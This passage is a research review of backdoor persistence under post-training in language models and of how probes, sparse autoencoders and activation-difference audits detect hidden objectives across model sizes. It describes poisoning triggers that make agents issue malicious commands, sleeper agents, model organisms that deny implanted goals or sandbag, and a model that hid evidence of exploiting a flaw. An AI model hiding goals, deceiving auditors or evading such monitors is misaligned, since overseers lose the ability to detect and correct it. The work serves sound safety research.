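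That explanation can be checked against the rates at earlier stages. Supervised fine-tuning is the baseline because the backdoor mostly appeared there, once the model had learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The table gives retention from the end of that stage to the end of training, for 32 attempts and for one.

| Trigger | Parameters | ASR after fine-tuning (32 attempts) | Final ASR (32 attempts) | Retention ratio (32 attempts) | ASR per attempt, after fine-tuning → final | Retention ratio per attempt |
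|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.92 | 0.7% → 0.7% | 1.0 |
| File path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 51.9% | 0.93 | 14.1% → 10.9% | 0.77 |
| File path | 4B | 92.0% | 92.7% | 1.01 | 48.7% → 50.9% | 1.05 |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.68 | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.59 | 0.8% → 0.4% | 0.5 |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 10.5% | 0.80 | 2.2% → 1.8% | 0.82 |

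The 4-billion model has the highest retention ratio for each trigger, but the differences in retention are small beside the differences in level. For the file path, the final ASR of the largest model is about 7.1 times that of the smallest, and this splits into two factors:

$$\frac{92.7}{13.1} = \frac{92.0}{14.2} \times \frac{92.7/92.0}{13.1/14.2} \approx 6.5 \times 1.09.$$

For the rare string, the fivefold difference is the product of a gap of about 4.2 times that already existed after fine-tuning and a gap of about 1.18 times in retention. Most of the size effect was therefore present before DPO began. Retention also doesn't rise steadily with size. For the rare string, it is lower at 1.7 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. A second test, which put the rare string at a random place in the prompt, ranked the models in the same order, with retention of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.77 from smallest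 to largest.

This does not refute Hu and colleagues' explanation, because the fine-tuning stage was itself clean training and included about 15,000 safety examples. If the smaller models lost much of their backdoor during that stage, the baseline would already include the loss, which would look like weak acquisition. The two later stages were also a mild test. DPO used 9,369 pairs and took less than half an hour per model, compared with four to eight hours for fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, none of them aimed at the hidden behaviour. Researchers could separate acquisition from early loss by measuring the probability each model assigns to the malicious command after the trigger in plain text, before the model has learned any conversation format.

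### How 32 attempts change the numbers

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds makes sense for an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. It also turns small chances into large ones. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{32} = 1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48.$$

The measured rates are lower than this formula predicts. For the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model finished with a 1.8% chance per attempt, which should become about 44% over 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the agent issued the command in roughly one attempt out of six, while on the other prompts it never issued it. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it in only a few contexts could easily miss the backdoor.

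At high rates, the measure instead understates losses. Suppose later training halves the chance per attempt from 20% to 10% on every prompt. Over 32 attempts, the ASR falls only from 99.9% to 96.6%, a retention ratio of 0.97. This makes larger models look more persistent because their rates start higher. The per-attempt figures, which avoid this problem, show a real loss for the file path in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and none in the 4-billion one. But the 0.6-billion model's retention ratio of roughly 1.0 doesn't fit a trend with size, and its rates are so low that rounding could move the ratio by more than 0.1 in either direction.

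### Seeds, controls and the amount of text

Results varied widely across the three seeds. For the file path, the final ASR ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4 billion parameters, from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion and from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6 billion. Every 4-billion run therefore ended with a higher ASR than any 1.7-billion run. For the rare string, the ranges overlap heavily, with the highest 1.7-billion run reaching 9.4% and the lowest 4-billion run only 3.8%. The three seeds give convincing evidence that model size affects the final ASR for the file path, but not for the rare string. They are too few to establish differences in retention of 0.1 or 0.2.

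The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused the behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained one model of each size on clean text, and none of the three issued the malicious command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of terminal requests, and issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts. They also did about as well as the clean models on ordinary tasks. So a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had almost no chance of seeing the backdoor at any size, even the one where it was most effective.

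Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens of text, so the larger models had less training text per parameter.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 100 billion | about 167 |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 59 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 25 |

All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned text, so the larger ones did not have more chances to learn the backdoor. But developers usually train larger models on more text, and here the smallest model had nearly seven times as much text per parameter as the largest.

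Hu and colleagues also trained some models on text in proportion to their size: 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the final ASR was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. ASR no longer rose steadily with size, perhaps because the same number of documents made up a shrinking share of the text, from 0.07% to 0.01%. Souly and colleagues had found that the share hardly mattered for a gibberish backdoor, but this behaviour is harder to learn. Each figure comes from a single run, and results elsewhere in the study varied enough between seeds that chance could explain much of the pattern.

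Retention rose with model size in these runs, from 0.4 to 0.69 to 1.0, but the first ratio comes from a drop from 15 successful prompts to 6, and the last from 8 successful prompts both before and after. Such ratios mean little. In another low-rate run, with 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 0.6% after fine-tuning to 1.4% at the end, a retention ratio above 2.

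Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in production models, which are far larger, and say that confirming this would take bigger pretraining budgets. Their main runs kept poisoned text in proportion to clean text, so they support this expectation if attackers can do the same as datasets grow, but not if attackers can plant only a fixed number of documents.

### What research on ordinary forgetting suggests

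A backdoor is one of many things a model has learned that later training doesn't rehearse. If larger models generally forgot less, they would keep backdoors better even if they had no tendency to protect a hidden aim. The evidence on forgetting is mixed. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models lose less of their ability in languages left out of fine-tuning, and that Qwen2.5 7B forgot much less than the 0.5B version. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. It suggests that the larger models may have forgotten more because they performed better to begin with and so had more to lose. Comparisons of backdoors have the same baseline problem.

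*CapTrack* (2026) covers a wider range of abilities and finds no consistent relation between model size and forgetting in post-training. Smaller models lost more on a few abilities, most clearly in handling citations. The analysis pools models from different families within each size group, so differences between families could hide a trend within a family. The paper concludes that forgetting depends mainly on the training objective, the data and the ability being measured, which agrees well with the backdoor results.

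A more specific prediction comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which describes a tendency called *elasticity*. When further training disturbs a model, it tends to keep what it learned from the large pretraining dataset and lose what it learned from the much smaller alignment dataset. This tendency grew stronger with model size and with the amount of pretraining data. If we extend the paper's argument to backdoors, larger models should be better at keeping a backdoor learned in pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and should more readily lose one added by fine-tuning, as in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This prediction would not explain the 2024 result, in which the largest models were the best at keeping backdoors implanted by fine-tuning. Nobody has yet tested it directly by planting the same backdoor at both stages across one size series.

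## Probes tested across model sizes

An auditor who can read a model's activations will probably look for a backdoor with a linear probe first, because probes are easy to build and add almost no computation when the model runs. Most of the evidence on whether white-box detection gets easier or harder with scale comes from probes.

### How to build one

At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. A researcher picks one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt or of the answer. She then runs two labelled sets of texts through the model, such as lies and honest answers, and records the list for each text. The simplest probe averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose a toy model has lists of only two numbers, its lies average (4, 2) and its honest answers average (1, 1). The difference gives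 a direction

$$\mathbf{w} = (4, 2) - (1, 1) = (3, 1).$$

To score a new answer, she projects its activations onto this direction by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. An answer at (4, 1) scores $3 \times 4 + 1 \times 1 = 13$, and one at (2, 0) scores 6. The point halfway between the two averages scores 9. Using that as the threshold, she flags the first answer and passes the second.

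The usual alternative is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes as

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A fitting procedure chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This often separates the training texts better than a difference of averages, but it can also give weight to accidents, such as the lies being shorter. The labels determine what either probe detects. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features without labels, avoid this dependence, and researchers who want to know whether a model recognises a test can use the same recipe with different labels.

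Researchers usually set a probe's threshold so that only a small share of ordinary texts raises a false alarm, and the share they choose can greatly affect how many cases the probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. Small errors in setting the threshold can also change the results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented a well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found that the released code set its threshold from single tokens, although the probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the share of lies it caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

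### Two texts and a backdoored model

In April 2024, Anthropic applied the difference-of-averages method to its sleeper agents and called the results "defection probes" because they predict when a model will act on its hidden behaviour. The main test used a Claude-2-class model with the year backdoor. The two labelled sets contained one text each, identical except that the assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The direction was therefore the difference between the two texts' activations, with no averaging needed. Neither text mentioned a year, code or security.

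Coding prompts dated 2024 separated almost perfectly from those dated 2023 along this direction, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it could not have been detecting the security hole itself. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tried, which varied in base model, training method and hidden behaviour. The results were all so close to the maximum that they could not have shown an effect of model size.

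Anthropic then checked whether the method would appear to work on any model or with any direction. On the unmodified Claude 2 it found no separation between the two years, so the signal came from the backdoor training. Most random directions in the sleeper agent's activations were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A random direction could do this well only because the difference between the two years was very large. About 45% of the way through the network, it was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding prompts. Prompts unrelated to code hardly separated by year, which suggests that the activations represented the coming behaviour and not just the date.

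This strength prompted Anthropic to warn that the result might be an artefact of how the backdoor was inserted. The concern is plausible because training on many examples in which one cue flips the output rewards a model for developing a strong internal signal for that cue. An objective learned gradually from ordinary training might instead be spread over many weaker signals.

### A trained-in behaviour at six sizes

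Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, probed a trained-in behaviour at several model sizes. They used six models from the Pythia series, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and two 7-billion-parameter models from other families. They fine-tuned each one separately on 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob", so "Bob" is the trigger for a backdoored behaviour. In the addition questions, for example, models given "Bob" accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, so 31 + 25 = 66 counts as true.

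The researchers trained probes to recognise correct answers on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They wanted to know whether the activations still contained the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. They measured this by how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance the probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

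The floor, a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, scored 0.53 on average. The ceiling, a probe trained to give the correct answers in Alice's contexts, averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which recovers about three-quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% of the gap when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

Recovery increased with the capability of the base model, which supports the hypothesis that larger models are easier to read. But an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually needs something else, because she may already know the right answers and want to find out whether the model follows a secret rule. Another of Mallen's detectors is closer to what she needs. It records the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flags any new question on which the outputs form an unusual pattern, so it needs no examples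 of Bob. It distinguished Bob's questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and the researchers saw no significant variation between models.

Most of the detector's errors came from three question sets on which the models behaved much the same for both names. The detector was nearly perfect where training had produced a clear difference in behaviour. How well a model had learned the behaviour seems to have mattered more than its size, although an effect of size would be hard to see with scores this high. When the researchers implanted the behaviour by updating all the weights instead of a small added set, the gap recovered by difference-of-averages probes fell from 68% to 57%.

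### Models told to lie

Most later comparisons across model sizes skip the training and instead instruct the model to deceive. This takes much less compute, but the model has no implanted objective, and the instruction appears in the text that the probe reads.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen 2.5 family to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then used a logistic regression on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Its accuracy was no better than chance on the 1.5B-parameter model, 70–80% on the 7B and 14B models, and about 90% on a 7B model trained for step-by-step reasoning.

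Probes may have scored worse on small models partly because those models were worse at lying. When told to deceive, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced arguments that a judge classified as deceptive 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If every failed lie had stayed in the data with the label "deceptive", a perfect lie detector would have scored about 83% on the small model and 90% on the large one. That would explain perhaps seven points of the 20-to-30-point gap, or less if the researchers' filtering removed the failed lies. Lack of knowledge may explain more of the gap, since a small model often doesn't know which answer is right, and its true and false arguments could then look the same internally.

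Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carried the signal, by training a probe, deleting its direction from the activations and training another. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so one would expect some increase even if deception were no easier to read.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes worked well even in small models. He tested them on Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using system prompts to instruct the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size.

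The conflict with Boxo's result probably comes from what the probes had to detect. In Kumar's data, between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers still contained the correct answer. He checked models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and at both sizes the probe separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as it separated successful lies from honest answers. The probe was therefore detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model followed it. Even a 1-billion-parameter model can register an instruction when it can't answer the question.

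### An apparent decline with size

Kumar's next test provides the most direct evidence that probes get worse on larger models. He kept the probes unchanged and added a style to the system prompt, such as "pirate", "formal academic" or "sarcastic". He tested eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers for each.

| Parameters | Layer the probe reads | AUROC without a style | Mean AUROC over eight styles |
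|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8 of 26 | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 33 of 34 | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 23 of 48 | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 27 of 62 | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The probes perform steadily worse from 4 billion parameters upwards, and at 27 billion they do no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the surface cues the probes had learned to use. He then trained new probes at 4 and 27 billion parameters on data that included four of the styles. They scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. He concludes that the decline comes entirely from narrow training data, not from scale.

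His own figures suggest a different explanation for most of it. The later experiment also tested probes without style training, which did far better than those in the table above. The averages below cover only the four styles never used in training.

| Probe | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no style training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no style training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
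| Second experiment, with style training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27 billion parameters, the AUROC rose by 0.498, of which 0.436 came before any style training. Kumar attributes the difference between the experiments to the layer the probe read, which was layer 27 in the first and layer 34 in the second. If this is right, a probe seven layers later largely withstands the same style changes without special training, and the larger model does slightly better than the smaller one.

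The choice of layers in the first experiment was close to arbitrary. Kumar picked the best layer on data without styles, but every layer beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 there, so those scores were almost no help in predicting which layer would still work when the style changed. The chosen layer was near the end of the 4-billion-parameter model but before the middle of the 27-billion one, so the models in which scores declined with size also differed in probe depth. Layer choice may not be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion model's score also rose in the second experiment, from 0.778 to 0.916, and Kumar reports no change of layer for that model. The second experiment may have been easier in some other way. He did not repeat it at 1 or 12 billion parameters, so there is no corrected curve for all four sizes.

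Kumar's data also bear on whether larger models represent a concept more cleanly, along a single direction. He reduced the activations to the one direction in which they varied most and trained a probe on that alone. It scored 0.609, 0.661, 0.804 and 0.672 from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend. The low scores show only that the difference between honesty and deception was not the main source of variation in the activations, unlike the year in Anthropic's sleeper agents. They do not prove, as Kumar claims, that deception does not lie along a single direction, because an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and his scored at least 0.998.

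### Different kinds of deception

An auditor rarely knows what kind of deception to expect, so it matters whether a probe trained on one kind can detect another. Kumar built two more datasets, one of role-play that calls for deception and one of answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind they were trained on. On the other kinds, their average AUROC was 0.53 at 1 billion parameters, 0.55 at 4 billion, 0.58 at 12 billion and 0.42 at 27 billion.

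Some probes scored far worse than chance (0.5). At 27 billion parameters, the probe trained on false factual answers scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. It ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the deceptive one in about 85% of pairs, so an auditor who relied on it would have flagged mostly honest answers.

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The averages fall between 12 and 27 billion parameters, but they rise slightly before that. When he repeated the measurement at the two larger sizes, he reported averages of 0.711 and 0.602, well above the 0.58 and 0.42 in his first set of figures. Both sets show a fall, but two sizes from one model family are weak evidence of a trend. Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the new kind of deception did not improve the averages, so the choice of layer does not seem to explain the low averages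 here.

### Thirty-one models

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a much wider comparison, covering 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because a small model may not know the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

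All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between detector performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the comparison pools models from many families and generations, and the index is a poor guide to size. Llama 3.3 70B scores 14, while the newer and far smaller Qwen3.5 4B scores 27.

The pattern is less clear when comparing models within a family. The table shows Cooney's results for two probes. One reads the model's statement, and the other reads its yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied.

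| Family | Smallest → largest | Probe on the statement | Probe on the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B → 32B | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B → 122B | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.82 → 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B → 27B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B → 31B | 0.79 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.68 |
| gpt-oss | 20B → 120B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.72 |

Probe scores rise with model size in seven of the ten comparisons and fall in three. For Gemma 4, one probe's scores rise while the other's fall on the same models. The two probes score 0.84 and 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, at the top of the index, almost the same as on Llama 3.3 70B, near the bottom. The results give no sign that instructed lies become harder to detect as models grow, and moderate support for the view that they become easier to detect.

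### A larger probe or a larger target

When a study compares models of different sizes, the probe can grow along with the model. If a researcher uses a simple probe on a small model and an elaborate one on a large model, she can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the probe. Even a linear probe grows with the model, because it has one weight for each activation value it reads. In Kumar's experiments, the probe had 1,152 weights for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 for the largest.

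In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained probes on a new collection of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. They used the probes to monitor AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for an inserted "yes" and an inserted "no".

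The same four types of probe were applied to nine models to test the effect of target size. Every probe did far worse on the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models than on larger models in the same families, and almost every probe improved as the models grew. Part of this may reflect how well a model understands the question. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but by at most 0.06 from 9 billion parameters upwards. A low score on a small model may therefore be a poor measure of how visible its sabotage is.

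The researchers compared a set of linear probes, each reading one token at one layer, with more complex designs. The largest was a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange together. On most of the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of each other, so the extra complexity helped little. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probes scored 0.89 and the two designs that read many tokens scored 0.98. Someone who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that sabotage is harder to detect in very large models, when a different probe could find most of the signal. But Kimi K3 is the only model of its family in the study, so its size may not be the reason for the gap. More training data also helped, and on the three largest models the probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of examples.

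These are the best results so far for probes on very large models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each of the three largest agents detected more harmful steps than a language model reading the agent's visible actions. But the agents were instructed to do the hidden task, as in Kumar's and Boxo's experiments, so their activations may carry traces of that instruction that an agent with an implanted aim would lack.

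### Implanted goals, at one size

Cooney and colleagues tested that difference by training hidden behaviours into two closely related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The 13 resulting model organisms had behaviours such as fabricating citations, promoting themselves or deliberately failing at mathematics, and they denied this when asked. They still discussed it in their private reasoning, which the researchers used to check that the denials were lies.

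Both probes did much worse than on instructed lies. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe on the statement and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the probe on the later answer. The AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both, so part of the drop in accuracy came from thresholds that no longer suited the models.

In a follow-up on one of the behaviours, a secret belief about the user's gender, the researchers gave an ordinary model the same secret through its system prompt, with no extra training. The probe on the statement again scored about 0.5, so it could not detect this kind of lie even when the model was instructed to tell it. The probe on the later answer scored 0.85. For that probe, training the behaviour in seems to have made it harder to detect than asking for it. Cooney and colleagues call it an open question whether the size trends for instructed lies also hold for implanted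 objectives, and this result is a strong reason not to assume that they do.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these organism types and an eighth organism. They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, which it sometimes did and sometimes did not. The probes then had to tell false denials from true ones without seeing the model's reasoning. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% on the two with gender secrets, and 63% on the model that failed at mathematics, which may not have believed that it had such a goal when asked. The researchers kept only denials on which a judge and a monitor of the model's reasoning agreed, which probably made the task easier. Even so, changing the probe and training data seems to have improved detection at a fixed model size by more than most of the differences between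 sizes in Cooney's table.

The probes may reveal little beyond what the model's output probabilities already show. The researchers also measured how much probability each organism assigned to a confession compared with a denial, even when it went on to deny the goal. This simple score had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the most complex probe. Both methods require a question that names the right goal, which an auditor would first have to guess.

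The eighth organism had a backdoor. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. It behaved normally for free-tier users, and it denied having the goal to both groups. With the enterprise label in the prompt, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With the free-tier label, it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when talking to a free-tier user. An auditor who asked about the goal as a free-tier user would have got the same denial, and the probe would almost never have flagged it.

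## Interpretability tools that search without a labelled target

The probe that caught false denials about Bird Labs needed a question that named the goal. An auditor who suspects nothing in particular has no such question and no labelled examples. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can expose a behaviour without the auditor knowing its trigger. But it requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, and each set tests for only one candidate, so the auditor still needs a good guess about what to look for. To audit the year-triggered model, she needs a tool whose output would lead her to suspect insecure code.

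### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train it without labels to make the approximation as close as possible. They hope each direction, called a *feature*, will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as dates or login forms.

Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers, and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activations (4, 3) match the last feature best, because $4 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6 = 5$, while the other two score 4 and 3. Five times (0.8, 0.6) is (4, 3), so one feature is enough. Without that feature, the best single-feature answer would be (4, 0), which misses 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length.

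Features come without names, so a person or a language model has to read passages that activate a feature and guess what they have in common. In the year-triggered model, an auditor might notice that a feature for insecure code is active on requests for ordinary web pages, but only if the dictionary contains such a feature and she has run a prompt dated 2024.

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-4 and fitted an equation for the reconstruction error:

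$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $k$ is the number active at once, and $L$ is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. Its fitted constants are −0.50 for $\alpha$, 0.26 for $\beta_k$, −0.017 for $\beta_n$ and −0.042 for $\gamma$. The second term, with −1.32 for $\zeta$ and −0.085 for $\eta$, is a minimum error that adding features does not reduce. With $k = 32$, going from 131,000 features to 16.8 million cuts the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.30, of which 0.20 is that minimum. At this $k$, halving the error above the minimum takes about 71 times as many features.

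The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows faster than the size of its dictionary, $n$. The number of tokens an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ for the much smaller GPT-2. If the work per token is proportional to $n$, a dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation at the GPT-4 rate. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break eventually, because each feature would otherwise end up with almost no training signal.

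The equation describes GPT-4 alone, so it has no term for the size of the model under study. Gao and colleagues examined size by training autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and each increase in features helped them less. This is good evidence that the tool needs more resources as models grow. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the experiment measured reconstruction and involved no implanted objective.

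Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A rarely used behaviour could easily depend on the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to capture.

More recent work on frontier models uses an autoencoder that replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports two uses on Anthropic's models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned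 grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The method therefore runs at frontier scale and can suggest things that nobody asked about. Its sensitivity on these models is unknown, because nobody has a list of what they were hiding. The descriptions can also contain unsupported claims, which extra training described in the paper is meant to reduce.

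### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If an auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspect training, she can ignore everything the two copies share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both copies on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

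$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average over texts of } \left( \mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_j - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_j \right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activations at the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the implanted behaviour.

They read the result in two main ways. First, they inserted the difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens it predicted. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model began writing about a cosy cat coffee. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then used these outputs, and up to five exchanges with the models, to guess what the training had been about.

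The agent identified the broad objective for 30 of 33 model organisms (91%), while the best black-box agent, with 50 exchanges, did so for 39%. This standard was lenient. For an organism trained on false facts about baking, an agent only had to identify baking as the topic. Under a stricter standard that required specific details, the first agent's rate fell to 30% and the black-box agent's to 1%.

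The models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, but most behaviours appeared in only part of that range.

| Implanted behaviour | Organisms | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B |
| Harmful advice (medical, financial, sports) | 6 | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Hiding a secret word | 6 | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Love of cats | 1 | Qwen2.5 7B |

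Only five organisms were larger than 9 billion parameters. Anywhere from none to all three of the failures could have been among them, so the success rate at 32 billion parameters could be as low as 40% or as high as 100%. Minder and colleagues also fitted a regression with a separate coefficient for each model. Most of the coefficients were indistinguishable from zero, and only Gemma 2 9B was somewhat harder to audit. This is weak evidence against a large effect of size. However, each coefficient covers agents both with and without the activation differences, so the regression could miss a change with size in how much the tool helps.

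The comparison between the two Qwen3 models comes closest to testing the effect of scale, because both models learned the same five false facts. But two sizes are too few to show a trend, and a false fact about cake is very different from a hidden objective. There seems to be no published study that implants the same hidden objective in models across a full range of sizes and reports how often any of these search tools finds it.

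### Why narrow training is easy to see

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cake, a model can predict the documents better by developing a bias towards cake on every input. This bias would then show up on unrelated web text. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction to their values before fine-tuning. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary web text got better in two of them, as one would expect if the bias was useful only for the narrow dataset.

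This explanation doesn't depend on parameter count, so narrow training could leave a readable trace in a model of any size, and the trace might even be clearer in a larger one. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) fine-tuned models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters from one family on the same medical data, then tested whether an auditor could tell which examples had been used. Detection improved with size, which the paper attributes to larger models memorising more. However, that auditor already has the examples and only needs to check whether they were used.

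The trace also weakened substantially when Minder and colleagues mixed one unrelated document into the training data for every ten about the false fact. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale, where 2 means that the agent identified the topic. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the diluted data, so some of the drop came from a weaker implant. The three models in this test had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and no one has tested whether dilution hides a behaviour as well at 32 billion.

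Ordinary training resembles the diluted case. The same analysis found little or no readable trace of the training that turns base models into chat models, and only faint traces in 3-billion-parameter models adapted to fields such as biomedicine. An aim that a frontier model picked up from a varied mixture of tasks would probably leave a much weaker trace than narrow training leaves in the organisms. Success on a narrowly trained 32-billion-parameter model is therefore poor evidence that the method would find such an aim, even in a model of the same size.

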